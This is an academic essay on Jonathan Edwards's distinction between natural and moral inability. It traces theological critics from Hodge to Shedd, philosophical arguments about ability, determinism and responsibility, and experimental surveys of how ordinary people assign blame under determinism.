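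Taylor combined a largely Calvinist account of how widespread sin is with a libertarian account of choice. The revivalist Charles Finney, whose lectures Wesley Center Online reproduces, also attacked Edwards for describing a natural ability that does not include the power to will.

### Alexander, Hodge and Shedd

Princeton Seminary was a centre of more conservative Calvinism, but its first professor, Archibald Alexander, defended the distinction. In *An Inquiry into that Inability Under Which the Sinner Labours* (1831), he wrote that courts and families use it all the time, and that even people who reject it make it in other words. He thought its critics had usually misunderstood it. Jacob Jones Janeway worried more about its supporters. In *An Essay on the Inability of Sinners*, he accepted the distinction if preachers stated it carefully, but complained that some were telling sinners they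 had "full ability to repent and believe".

Charles Hodge, Alexander's pupil and later his colleague, thought talk of natural ability was misleading in itself. In his *Systematic Theology* (1872–73), he agrees that sinners keep their reason, conscience and will. But he says "ability" means having everything necessary to do something, and sinners lack something necessary to love God. In his view, saying they are able to love God is like telling an uneducated man that he can appreciate the *Iliad* because he has the same faculties as a scholar.

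Hodge also attacks the statement that people can love God if they will. If "will" means the power to decide, the statement is false, because nobody can start loving someone by deciding to. If "will" includes the affections, the statement means only that we can love God if we do love him. Edwards could accept that this is a truism and reply that it supports his view, since sinners lack only love. But this reply does not explain how sinners can acquire that love, so Hodge is right that preachers should not present the statement as good news about sinners' powers.

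The *Iliad* example causes a problem for Hodge too. We excuse the uneducated man for not appreciating the poem, but Hodge does not want to excuse the sinner. He therefore says that inability removes an obligation only when it comes from the limits of our created nature. Nobody can justly require a blind person to see or a child to understand calculus. When the inability comes from moral corruption, the obligation remains.

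Calvin and Calvinism's *William Shedd (1820-1894) on the Distinction Between Moral and Natural Inability* reproduces another conservative criticism, from the *Dogmatic Theology* of the American Presbyterian William G. T. Shedd. Shedd thinks Edwards contradicts himself by saying that moral necessity can be as absolute as natural necessity, but also that moral inability is not properly inability. For Shedd, a sinner's moral necessity of sinning is the same thing as his moral inability to obey.

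Edwards can answer the charge of contradiction by distinguishing two senses of "necessary" and "unable". Neither word fits the sinner in the ordinary sense, which implies trying and failing, but both fit in the philosophical sense. Still, he emphasises the ordinary sense when he discusses inability and the philosophical sense when he discusses necessity, which makes the sinner sound more capable than he is.

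Shedd illustrates this with a story from Pascal. Robbers wound a traveller, and a surgeon tells him that he has enough strength to continue his journey because he still has his legs. When the traveller asks whether he has the strength to use them, the surgeon admits that he will never walk without supernatural help. The Calvin and Calvinism site replies that a man who cannot move his legs has a physical defect, unlike the sinner. That is true, but Shedd's complaint is about calling something an "ability" when, like the traveller's legs, it is not enough to let a person act.

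Shedd's more damaging point is that if people do their duty by fully willing what God commands, as Edwards thinks, a willing prisoner can obey God despite his natural inability. Natural inability can make people fail in this inward duty only by preventing them from having the right will, as a defect of the understanding might.

### Whether a darkened understanding excuses

Edwards counts defects "in the faculty of understanding" among the causes of natural inability, which he says excuses. But Reformed theologians also taught that sin darkens the understanding. A critic can combine the two doctrines:

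1. If a defect of understanding makes someone unable to do something, the inability is natural and excuses.
2. Fallen people cannot love God because they cannot see how good he is.
3. Their failure to see this is a defect of understanding.
4. So their inability to love God is natural and excuses.

Hodge gives the best Reformed defence of the second premise. He argues that it explains nothing to say sinners fail to love God because they are not inclined to, since we still need to know why an infinitely lovely God does not attract them. He finds the answer in Paul's statement that the "natural man" cannot know spiritual things because knowing them requires spiritual discernment. We have to see something as good before we can love it, so sinners' blindness comes before their lack of love. This blindness also "lies below the will", so they cannot remove it by choosing.

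Amyraut explains the blindness in the opposite way. In his example, a student fails to see the value of temperance because his desires prevent him. If they subsided, he could see it with the intelligence he already has. On this view, blindness to God's goodness comes from a bad heart, so by Edwards's rule on ignorance it is moral rather than natural and does not excuse the sinner.

Hodge rejects a general version of this theory, in which only the affections are corrupt and people judge rightly once their affections improve. His argument that love needs an object is sound, but it does not prove that the blindness always comes first. A man may avoid thinking about a neighbour's good qualities because he envies her, and then find nothing in her to like, so that his envy and his ignorance reinforce each other. We cannot use Edwards's rule to judge a failure that comes from both.

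Another reply is that sinners' understanding is not defective in the sense Edwards meant. Amyraut distinguishes grasping what a doctrine says from assenting to it, and thinks unbelievers can grasp it. Fuller adds that someone constitutionally unable to understand or love a truth would be equally unable to hate it. People do hate the gospel, so they must understand something of it. But they may miss what makes it attractive. A tone-deaf man can hate concerts without hearing what others enjoy in them, and we do not blame him for failing to love music.

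Hodge accepts that sinners are blind in this way but denies that this excuses them. He says an inability is compatible with obligation only if it "arises from sin and is removed by the removal of sin". This rule correctly excuses us in Amyraut's story about the eyes, because our blindness would have come from Adam's sin but making us holy would not restore our sight. Spiritual blindness goes away when God renews a person, so Hodge does not excuse it.

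The rule works only if spiritual blindness is part of a person's sinfulness. Hodge thinks it is, because he holds that some states of mind are right or wrong in themselves, whether or not we can control them. That is plausible for malice, but less so for spiritual blindness. His view also means abandoning Edwards's simpler view that people are always excused if they lack the capacity to understand.

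Hodge's appeal to experience raises a further difficulty. He says that sinners who recognise their condition have tried a thousand times to make themselves holy and "would give a thousand worlds" to succeed. They sound like Edwards's repentant prisoner, though Edwards would reply that they dislike only the consequences of sin. Hodge points out that such people blame themselves and never use their inability as an excuse. But people sometimes feel guilty about things that are not their fault, as when a driver who did nothing wrong hits a child.

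On Edwards's definition, whether a person's inability to see God's goodness is moral or natural depends on what would happen if their heart changed and their understanding stayed the same. If they would then see it, their inability was moral. If they would want to see it and still fail, their inability was at least partly natural, and Edwards would have to excuse them to that extent. We cannot tell from conversion which is true, because Hodge and other Reformed theologians teach that God renews the mind and the heart together.

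## The objection that being unable to will is a real inability

Edwards says that a drunkard can leave his glass alone because he would do so if he chose to. His critics ask whether the drunkard can make that choice. If he cannot, it is no help to him that his hand would obey it. They argue as follows:

1. I can do something only if I can will to do it.
2. When my prevailing motive is against doing it, I cannot will to do it.
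3. So when my prevailing motive is against doing it, I cannot do it.

Edwards himself accepts the second premise, since he teaches that the prevailing motive always determines the will. The dispute is therefore about the first premise and whether "can" has the same meaning throughout the argument.

### How the libertarian critics built the objection

Reid gives the best defence of the first premise. He defines moral liberty as a person's power over the determinations of their own will, so someone who freely unlocks a door also had the power not to will it. Defenders of necessity replied that nothing is in our power except what depends on our will, so the will itself cannot be. Reid thinks they misread a common saying, which makes an exception for the will itself, just as people who say that everything depends on God do not mean that God depends on himself. Willing is the means by which we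 do things, and he finds it contradictory to say that an end is in someone's power when the necessary means is not. Ordinary cases support this. If a man needs a key to open a safe and cannot get the key, he cannot open the safe.

Charles Finney argued against Edwards from Edwards's own account of commands. If people do their duty by fully willing it, as Edwards held, then a power only to carry out choices is irrelevant to duty, and Finney calls it "no ability at all" in *Natural Ability*. On this account, a paralysed woman who wills to help her neighbour has done everything God requires, while a healthy man who cannot will it lacks the only power he needs to do his duty. Finney's argument goes slightly too far, because Edwards also excuses people whose understanding is too weak for the inward act, but most sinners don't have that excuse.

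Finney then argues that moral inability must be either a natural inability or simply disobedience. If it means that motives necessitate the wrong choice, the sinner has no power to will rightly. He thinks this is as natural an inability as any, because all human power works through the will. If it means only that the right will is missing, it is the same thing as disobedience and cannot explain why a man disobeyed. Edwards could welcome this second description, since nobody can plead an offence as the excuse for committing it. But he cannot rely on it alone, because he also teaches that the sinner's motives make any other choice impossible.

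Edwards had said that natural necessity overpowers a person's opposition, whereas nobody can oppose a moral necessity while under it. Samuel West, in *Essays on Liberty and Necessity* (1793), replies that Edwards's own theory includes many cases of overpowered opposition. Stronger motives overcome weaker ones that oppose them, people make choices that their reason opposes, and people try to prevent their own future choices and fail. West argues that if being overpowered by a superior force excuses a person under natural necessity, it should also excuse a person under moral necessity.

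He adds that a weaker motive must be a weaker act of will, because Edwards hardly distinguishes finding something most agreeable from choosing it. That does not follow. A traveller who takes the train because she likes it slightly better than the coach has not also weakly chosen the coach.

West has better evidence in the example of a man who learned as a child to fear being alone in the dark. As an adult he knows the fear is absurd and wants to be rid of it, but he still feels it strongly even while he wills to oppose it. West concludes that "propensions", his word for inclinations, affections and passions, are distinct from acts of will. Edwards counted the affections as exercises of the will, so he has more trouble describing a man whose will and fear conflict.

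In *An Examination of President Edwards' Inquiry into the Freedom of the Will* (1845), Albert Taylor Bledsoe rejects the claim, made by many of Edwards's opponents, that moral and natural necessity are really the same. He grants that they connect different things, and that a person's will can oppose natural necessity but not moral necessity. But he thinks these differences make moral necessity worse. If someone ties my hand, I can still try to move it, so my will is still free. Moral necessity "reaches the seat of the mind" and leaves no freedom there.

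Bledsoe compares Edwards's liberty to that of a river, an example he takes from Thomas Hobbes. Water flows down freely when nothing blocks its channel, although the slope determines where it goes. The comparison is unfair to Edwards's account of moral agents, who must be able to grasp moral reasons, but fair to his definition of liberty, which ignores how people come by their choices.

The critics agreed that a blameworthy person needs the power to will otherwise, but they disagreed about what this power is. Reid thought that every choice is an effect and that the person causes it. Bledsoe denied that a choice is an effect, and called the motive a condition of choosing rather than a cause. Daniel Whedon, an American Methodist who published a reply to Edwards in 1864, distinguished causes that can have only one result in given circumstances from causes that can have any of several. He thought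 the will was the second kind, and denied that anything further must cause it to produce one result rather than another. Edwards would say that this leaves the choice unexplained, but Whedon thought that demanding such an explanation already assumes that the will works like a machine.

### Whether "cannot will if he wills" is an answer

Edwards answers that it is a contradiction to say a malicious man cannot will to be kind if he wills to. He also argues that no earlier choice can control the first choice. This is a good reply to anyone who says we choose our choices, but it doesn't work against Reid, who thinks the person causes the choice directly, without making another choice beforehand.

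Edwards's charge of contradiction shows that one sense of "can" does not apply to willing, but the malicious man may still be unable to will kindness in another sense. Asking whether a man would move his legs if he willed to tells us something about his legs, but everyone would will something if he willed it, including a man in a blind panic. Edwards infers that "unable" is the wrong word for the malicious man. But a test that everyone passes does not show that he is able either, just as a stone is not awake merely because it is never asleep.

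Edwards has a better reply in his distinction between the ordinary and philosophical senses of "necessary". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks that ordinary necessity excuses people but that it is a mistake to conclude that causal necessity does too. His critics therefore need cases in which an inability to will excuses people even though they could have acted if they had willed to, and twentieth-century philosophers supplied some.

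### The conditional analysis and the red candies

According to the conditional analysis of ability, "S can do A" means "S would do A if S chose to". Edwards's account of natural ability is an early version of this analysis. It suits compatibilists because the conditional can be true even when something else has determined S's choice.

In *Confession of a Reformed Philosopher*, John Wingard applies Edwards's distinction to eating a cobbler made of cockroaches. He is naturally able to eat it, since he could if he wanted to. But he finds it so disgusting that he could not want to, so he is morally unable.

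The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin raised a difficulty using the example of a golfer who misses a three-foot putt. The golfer has holed many putts like it and missed a few. It seems true that he could have holed this one, although he tried and failed. If so, people can have an ability without succeeding every time they choose to use it.

The American philosopher Keith Lehrer found a difficulty that matters more for Edwards. Someone offers red candies to a woman whose pathological fear of blood extends to eating anything the colour of blood. She would eat one if she chose to, so according to the conditional analysis she can. But her fear prevents her from choosing to, so she cannot.

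Adding that the woman must also be able to choose does not repair the analysis. If "able to choose" means that she would choose a candy if she chose one, this is Edwards's empty truth again, and she counts as able. If it means that she would choose a candy if she first chose to make that choice, we must ask whether she can make that earlier choice, and so on without end. The conditional analysis can describe what she is able to do with her hands and mouth, but it cannot explain what is wrong with her power of choice.

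### Bignon's defence

Guillaume Bignon (2014), in *The Distasteful Conditional Analysis of Ability*, defends compatibilism by asking less of the analysis. He separates two principles about blame:

- **The categorical principle:** people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise with everything inside and outside them exactly as it was.
- **The conditional principle:** people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise had their beliefs and desires inclined them to.

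Determinism conflicts only with the categorical principle, which Bignon rejects. He argues that his opponents' usual examples support only the conditional one. In one, a man without arms is not to blame for failing to embrace someone. David Widerker's Holly misses a friend's birthday party because her flight does not leave. David Copp's mail carrier cannot make the soufflé her supervisor demands because she does not know what a soufflé is. Peter van Inwagen imagines a person who is gagged and so cannot defend an absent man against slander. All of these people would have failed even if they had wanted to succeed, so the conditional principle is enough to excuse them.

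Bignon is right about these examples, but he agrees with van Inwagen that a compatibilist who merely proposes the conditional analysis has assumed the point at issue. He uses the analysis only to resist the claim that blame requires a categorical ability.

He is less careful when he says that libertarians cannot attack the conditional principle without refuting their own, because anyone with the categorical ability to do something must also have the conditional ability. That is plausible if conditional ability means that the person *could* succeed if they wanted to. If it means that they *would* succeed, Austin's golfer may be a counterexample. Suppose nothing determined whether his putt would go in. Then he could have holed it with everything exactly as it was, but it is false that he would hole it whenever he wanted to.

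Bignon admits that in a real sense the woman cannot eat the red candy. He also discusses Hugh McCann's objection that addicts, compulsives and people under duress would all have chosen differently if their strongest motives had been different, yet we doubt that they are responsible. Bignon answers that the conditional principle gives one requirement for blame, and that compatibilists may add others.

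This reply saves compatibilism but weakens Edwards's position that moral inability *never* excuses. Bignon needs only the weaker claim that it does not always excuse. If addicts fail some further requirement, a critic will ask what that requirement is and whether Edwards's sinner meets it.

### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen's best-known argument is that if determinism is true, everything we do follows from the remote past and the laws of nature. We have no choice about the past or the laws, so we have no choice about what we do. This argument does not depend on phobias or addictions.

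In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) he gave the argument a formal version. Let Np mean that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p is true. Let □p mean that p is true in every possible circumstance. He uses two rules:

- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Let H be a complete description of the world at some time before people existed, L the laws of nature, and A the proposition that Judas betrays Christ.

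1. □((H ∧ L) → A), which follows from determinism.
2. □(H → (L → A)), which restates 1.
3. N(H → (L → A)), from 2 by Alpha.
4. NH, because nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → A), from 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NA, from 5 and 6 by Beta.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that the two rules cannot both be right. Suppose I could have tossed a coin but did not. I had no choice about whether it failed to land heads, because I cannot make a coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. The rules then imply that I had no choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails. But I did, because I could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and preserved the argument by giving N a stricter meaning, so that Np is false if anyone could have done something that *might* have made p false.

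Edwards himself had argued similarly, from motives already fixed to the choice that follows from them. He would accept that Judas's betrayal was necessary but deny that this excuses Judas.

Wingard replies to a more general version of the objection, in which the causes may include God's decrees or the person's own psychology. Its crucial premise is that if I cannot do anything about one thing, and a second thing necessarily follows from it, I cannot do anything about the second either. Wingard asks whether "cannot" refers to natural or moral inability. I am naturally unable to change the past, because I could not change it even if I wanted to. But I may still be naturally able to refrain from an act that the past determines, because I would refrain if I had different desires. The premise is therefore false if "cannot" means natural inability throughout. If the conclusion is only that I am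 morally unable to refrain, Wingard accepts it, but he says his opponents beg the question when they add that freedom requires moral ability.

The first part of this reply depends on the conditional analysis, which implies that the woman with the fear of blood is able to eat the candy, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks she cannot. The second part is stronger, but a premise does not beg the question merely because an opponent rejects it. Libertarians can offer phobias and addictions as evidence that blame requires the power to choose differently.

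Wingard also says that independent evidence of this kind would make the consequence argument superfluous. It would not, because although the phobia may show that people need a power of choice, the consequence argument is meant to show that nobody has this power if determinism is true.

### Abilities as dispositions

Kadri Vihvelin, a contemporary compatibilist, thinks people can have the power to choose differently even if determinism is true. She compares abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even when nothing is striking it, and it would be just as fragile if the past guaranteed that nothing would ever strike it. Similarly, a woman who speaks French still has that ability when she is silent.

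On Vihvelin's account, a person is able to do something if they have some internal feature, such as a trained skill, that would make them succeed in a suitable proportion of the cases where they tried and kept it. The words "suitable proportion" allow for the golfer's miss. The requirement that they keep the feature covers strange cases in which trying would destroy the skill.

Vihvelin also treats the power to choose as a set of dispositions, including the disposition to choose in response to reasons. This avoids the empty question of whether people would choose something if they chose it. A man who merely dislikes candy would probably eat a red one if he had a good reason, such as not wanting to offend his host. The woman with the phobia would not, so we can say she lacks a power he has without deciding whether determinism is true.

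Reid had already described a way of speaking that libertarians can use against this account. We may say that a man tied to a chair can walk, meaning that he usually can and will be able to again. Strictly, he lacks that power while tied up, because a power that someone cannot exercise is no power. Similarly, a libertarian can allow that a determined person keeps a general skill at choosing well but deny that they can use it on this occasion. Vihvelin would answer that the man in the chair lacks an opportunity, whereas someone with a contrary desire has both the skill and the opportunity. This returns the two sides to the original question of whether a contrary desire is an obstacle like a rope.

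Her account is also awkward for a Calvinist. We would not call a glass fragile if it would survive any blow, and according to Reformed teaching, no unconverted person ever loves God as they should, however good the reasons they hear. A Calvinist might compare such a person to a fragile glass that survives a fall because it is thickly packed. But we can remove the packing without changing the glass, whereas the corruption is part of the sinner's character. The sinner seems to lack the disposition to love God if we keep that character the same and vary only the reasons, but may still have it if we keep only the faculties the same.

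### Frankfurt on blame without alternatives

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that blame does not require the power to do otherwise. In his story, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can make him do it, but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He will step in only if Jones is about to decide against the act. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he is as much to blame as if Black had not been there. Fischer and Ravizza's story of Joe, who pushes a child off a pier, has the same structure.

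Libertarians such as Widerker and Robert Kane ask how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, something has already determined it, and a libertarian will not agree that Jones is to blame. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide the other way before Black can stop him. This is a good objection to stories that depend on an earlier sign, but Frankfurt's defenders have constructed stories without one. Philosophers still disagree about whether any of these stories removes every alternative.

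Frankfurt's explanation of ordinary excuses is more useful to Edwards than the story about Black. Frankfurt thinks that when people say "I could not have done otherwise", we usually take them to mean that they had no other reason for what they did. For example, a bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint had no wish to help the robbers. Frankfurt therefore proposes that people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

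The proud rebel in Edwards's open prison cannot use the excuse that he stayed only because he had to. His contempt for the king makes him unable to come out and kneel, but it is also his reason for staying inside. This answers those, including Whitby, who think that any inability to do otherwise excuses. Some inabilities of the will may still excuse, namely those that move people to do what they do not really want to do.

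### Phobia, addiction and delirium

Lehrer's example has no moral importance as it stands, because nobody has a duty to eat candy. Suppose instead that a woman with the same fear finds a cyclist bleeding at the roadside. She knows how to bandage a wound and badly wants to help, but whenever she reaches towards the blood, she panics and pulls back. She could bandage the wound if she could bring herself to begin. By Edwards's definition she is morally unable to help, since a stronger motive prevents her. He says that moral inability never excuses, but most of us would excuse her at least in part.

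Edwards could reply that her motive, like that of the clerk who betrays a friend under torture, shows no ill will. But then calling her inability moral does not settle whether she is to blame.

Edwards might instead call the panic an obstacle outside her will, which would make her inability natural. West could say this because he separates passions from acts of will. Edwards cannot easily say it, since he treats the affections as exercises of the will. If he put fear outside the will, the rebel could argue that pride belongs there too.

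Frankfurt's work on addiction suggests a better way to distinguish these cases. In a 1971 paper, he observed that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay clean, and he wants to act on the second desire. He takes the drug anyway and feels helpless against the craving. A willing addict is just as dependent on the drug but is content to be, and he would try to restore his craving if it began to fade.

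Frankfurt thinks neither addict's will is free, because the craving will move both of them whatever they prefer. He still holds that the willing addict may be responsible for taking the drug. This addict takes it because he is addicted, but also because he wants the craving to move him.

Edwards's drunkard does not quite match either of Frankfurt's addicts, because his morning resolution opposes only his future drinking. The unwilling addict opposes his craving while it is moving him, much as West's man opposes his fear while he feels it. Edwards can still say that the craving was the prevailing motive. But Edwards supposed that such people object only to the consequences of their craving, and the unwilling addict also objects to the craving itself. This objection gives him an excuse that the willing addict does not have.

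Sinners who are content with their sins resemble Frankfurt's willing addict, so his view supports the Reformed verdict that they are to blame. It gives less support for blaming any sinners who sincerely hate what their own desires make them do.

Delusion is an easier case for Edwards, who had contrasted the malicious man with a "perfectly delirious" one. A delirious patient might hit his nurse because he thinks she is an assassin. He would have kept his hands still if he had chosen to, so by the conditional analysis he could have. Edwards still excuses him, because the fault is in his understanding.

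The patient's excuse therefore does not depend on what he would have done if he had willed it. The woman at the roadside cannot plead a lack of understanding or strength, since she knows that the cyclist needs help and her hands work.

### Whether responsiveness to reasons draws the line better

Fischer and Ravizza developed another test in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They look at the process that actually led to the act, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge. We keep that process the same and imagine that the person had different reasons. People are responsible, on this view, if the process is their own and is "moderately reasons-responsive", which has two parts:

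- **Receptivity:** the person would recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and some of these must be moral reasons.
- **Reactivity:** in at least one possible situation with a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person would do otherwise for that reason.

The test does not require that the person could have done otherwise in the actual circumstances. Joe is responsible for pushing the child because his own deliberation led him to do it, and that kind of deliberation responds to reasons. The device in his brain played no part, so we ignore it.

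The test handles several of the difficult cases well. The delirious patient fails on receptivity, because no evidence would persuade him that the nurse is a nurse. A malicious gossip passes, because she knows that her stories are cruel and would stop at once if her victim's lawyer walked in. Addicts may differ, since one man would give up the drug for an evening to keep his job, while another would not give it up to save his child. Edwards's definitions class both failures as moral inability, though we might reasonably blame the two men differently.

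Phobias suggest that the requirement of reactivity is too weak. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a man so afraid of leaving his house that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, though he would run outside if the house were on fire. This alone makes him reactive in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, but it hardly follows that he is to blame for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza think that someone who can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any, which is hard to believe of someone in a panic. We could require reactivity in a wider range of situations, and reduce blame as the range shrinks, but we would lose the sharp distinction Edwards wanted between inabilities that excuse and those that do not.

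The test is also harder to apply to love than to outward conduct. The lawyer's arrival gives the gossip a reason to keep quiet, but no reason to love her victim. A threat of punishment might likewise bring a sinner to church, though Edwards would not count that as loving God. The reason to love God is that God is good, and on the Reformed view no unconverted person responds to that reason as they should.

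Fischer and Ravizza, and perhaps Wallace, could still hold the sinner responsible if the same powers of deliberation respond to other moral reasons. On this one reason alone, the sinner does no better than the woman at the roadside, because neither acts on the reason that matters. She wants to act on it but panic prevents her, whereas Edwards's sinner does not want to, and Edwards has to rest the blame on that difference.

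## Whether ordinary people judge as Edwards says they do

Edwards thinks that ordinary people blame a wrongdoer for what he wants, without asking how he came to want it. In the third and fourth sections of Part IV, he says that being at fault, in the common view, means having one's heart wrong and doing wrong from it. People check only that the act was the man's own and that he did as he pleased. If they first had to settle what determined his will, Edwards argues, nearly everyone would live and die without any notion of fault, yet children show a sense of desert almost as soon as they can speak.

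Edwards thinks people who feel that necessity excuses wrongdoing are misled by words like "can't" and "must", which they learned as children in cases where the person really was excused. In his view, they imagine the wrongdoer sincerely trying to do better but being prevented by moral necessity.

His evidence is how people talk. An angry man who says that malice is in his enemy's very nature means to make the charge worse. But the theory also has consequences that an experiment could contradict:

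1. People will blame a willing wrongdoer even when they know that earlier causes made his choice certain.
2. They will blame him as much as a wrongdoer whose choice had no such causes.
3. They will blame someone who wants to do wrong more than someone who does the same thing reluctantly.
4. Those who excuse the determined wrongdoer will mostly be imagining that something overruled his will.
5. The pattern will hold in every nation, since Edwards attributes it to mankind in general.

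### Jeremy, Fred and Barney

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, tested the first prediction on Florida State University undergraduates who had not studied free will. In their story, a supercomputer uses the laws of nature and the complete state of the world twenty years before Jeremy Hall's birth to deduce that he will rob a bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195, and he does. Fifteen of 18 students (83%) judged him blameworthy. In a separate group, 16 of 21 said he robbed the bank of his own free will.

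Students might have noticed only that the computer predicted the robbery, and not that earlier events caused it. A second story therefore made the causes explicit. Identical twins, Fred and Barney, grow up in different families, and their genes and upbringing completely cause their beliefs and values. Fred's selfish family has taught him to value money above all else, so after deliberating he keeps a wallet containing $1,000. Barney, brought up by kind people, returns one. This story is closer to moral necessity than the first, because the causes work through what Fred cares about. Twenty-one of 35 students (60%) blamed Fred. A majority that small could arise by chance if people in general were evenly divided.

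These results favour the first prediction, though the groups were small. They do not test the second, because nobody read about a Fred whose values had no such causes. Fourteen of 21 students said Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank, but it is unclear what they meant. Edwards could take them to mean that Jeremy would have refrained if he had wanted to, while a libertarian could say they had not understood the story. When Jeremy instead saved a child, only 8 of 21 said he could have chosen not to, although 16 of 18 in another group praised him. Nahmias and colleagues point out that this fits Wolf's view that blame, but not praise, requires an alternative.

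### The tax cheat and the rapist

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) described two universes to students at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything, so each decision had to happen given the past. Universe B is the same except that the past does not completely cause human decisions. Over 90% of the students thought our universe was more like B.

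That is awkward for Edwards, who believed that only people confused by metaphysics think of the will as undetermined. Similarly, in an earlier study by Nichols, both children and adults were more likely to say that a pot of water had to boil than that a girl had to steal a candy bar, if everything beforehand had been the same. Still, people can believe that choices are undetermined without thinking that blame depends on it.

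Nichols and Knobe asked students whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no. Other students read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72% said he was fully responsible, although the figure was 50% for a shorter version of the story. The majority answers to the abstract question and the longer story contradict each other, since Bill cannot be fully responsible if nobody in his universe can be.

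The researchers suspected that anger at Bill made the difference, so they compared a man who rapes a stranger with a man who cheats on his taxes. Both had done the same thing many times before. Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions*, give the percentages who held each man fully responsible:

| | Undetermined universe | Determined universe |
|---|---|---|
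| Rapist | 95% | 64% |
| Tax cheat | 89% | 23% |

The tax cheat is the most damaging case for Edwards. He acts willingly and from settled habit, yet fewer than one student in four held him fully responsible when his choice was determined. Determinism also reduced the number who held the rapist fully responsible, which contradicts the second prediction. The question was about *full* responsibility, so some students may have thought that determinism only lessened the blame. But Edwards does not allow that moral necessity lessens blame either.

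Nichols and Knobe favor the explanation that strong emotion stops people from applying their own theory of responsibility, which is incompatibilist. They cite an experiment by Lerner and colleagues in which people judged unrelated cases of negligence more harshly after watching a bully beat up a teenager. If this explanation is right, the answers that agree with Edwards are mistakes by the students' own standards.

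Later evidence has weakened the explanation that emotion drives people's blame in concrete cases. Inarimori and colleagues describe a study in which patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotion still blamed wrongdoers in such cases. They also describe a meta-analysis that confirmed the gap between abstract and concrete questions but found, across 30 studies, that emotion had only a small effect. *Explaining Compatibilist Intuitions About Moral Responsibility* also objects that a judgment is not an error merely because emotion helped to produce it. Edwards would agree, since he thinks we naturally see resentment as a fitting response to wrongdoing.

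### Whether "determined" sounds like "overruled"

Edwards could say that the abstract question misled the students, because people learn to associate phrases like "had to happen" with excuses. There is some support for this. When Nahmias and colleagues asked students to define "determinism", some answered "the lack of free will" or said that people have a set fate, so the researchers kept the word out of their stories. But they also tried a version in which the computer deduces that it is physically impossible for Jeremy to do anything but rob the bank, and the results followed the same trend, so alarming wording is evidently not enough by itself to make people excuse him.

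The bypassing hypothesis, a more exact version of Edwards's idea, holds that people who withhold blame take determinism to mean that a person's wishes and decisions make no difference to what they do. Edwards would also excuse someone in that position, because the act would not come from the will. Nahmias, in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, similarly argues that mechanistic descriptions of the mind trouble people more than determinism does. For example, a reader who learns only which neurons moved Fred's hand may overlook his greed.

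Knobe and Nichols drew a different conclusion in a later paper, which *Moral Responsibility And The Self* discusses. They agree that people find it hard to blame someone whose behaviour is described in the terms of cognitive science, but they attribute this difficulty to stable features of how people understand the self rather than to confusion.

One way to test the bypassing hypothesis is to ask people whether Bill's wishes affect what he does, and see whether those who say no also excuse him. Even a strong correlation would not prove the hypothesis, because someone who already thinks that a determined choice is no real choice might say for that reason that Bill's decisions make no difference. The supposed confusion would then result from incompatibilism and could not explain it away.

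People who *blame* the determined wrongdoer may be confused as well. Adam Feltz and colleagues suggest that many of them would do so whatever the universe was like, even if fate made the act happen regardless of what the person wanted. Their answers would not support Edwards, who excuses anyone whose will makes no difference. Others may not accept the story's premise. *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility* (Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues, 2019) reports a large international survey in which 31% of those who read about Bill denied afterwards that earlier events had brought about the murder. The researchers left them out of the main analysis.

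Some people also seem to adjust their theory of free will to preserve responsibility. *Forget the Folk* reports an experiment in which participants who had read an argument about determinism were more likely to call determinism compatible with free will than those who had read one about indeterminism. This fits Edwards's belief that people blame before they theorise, but it makes their theories poor evidence for either side.

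### Wanting to do what one is forced to do

Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, tested whether people blame someone more for a wrong done under pressure if he wanted to do it. In their story, Bill discovers that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers then seize their plane and order Bill to shoot Frank, which he does. In some versions Bill wants to kill Frank and feels no reluctance, while in others the order horrifies him.

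The pressure also varied. Bill faced three distracted hijackers whom he might have resisted, or eight whom he could not, or he received a drug that made him unable to disobey. Two groups of students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, 72 in the first experiment and 48 in the second, rated his responsibility from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

| | Three hijackers | Eight hijackers | Drug |
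|---|---|---|---|
| Bill wants to kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Bill does not want to | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

Students held Bill more responsible when he wanted to kill Frank, at every level of pressure, as the third prediction requires. But if only the heart mattered, the ratings in the top row should be about the same. When 48 Princeton students read a version in which Bill tracked Frank down and shot him with no hijackers involved, their average rating was 6.44.

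Edwards can explain some of the decline. The eight hijackers threaten to kill Bill and ten other passengers as well as Frank, so Bill has a good reason to shoot, whatever his private motive. The drugged Bill sees his hand move without willing it and feels like a puppet. That is natural necessity, so Edwards would blame this Bill for his murderous wish but not for the shot. The drug case therefore reveals little about moral necessity, because the drug bypasses Bill's will instead of acting through it.

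In unpublished pilot studies, Nahmias and colleagues described a person whose brain someone had manipulated so that he would deliberate and act in a certain way. Almost everyone judged him neither free nor responsible. If he acted willingly, people were excusing him because of what caused his will, and Edwards says they never consider that. Philosophers have used such cases to argue against compatibilism. But most of the students these researchers surveyed did blame Jeremy and Fred, so people seem to care about some causes of the will and not others.

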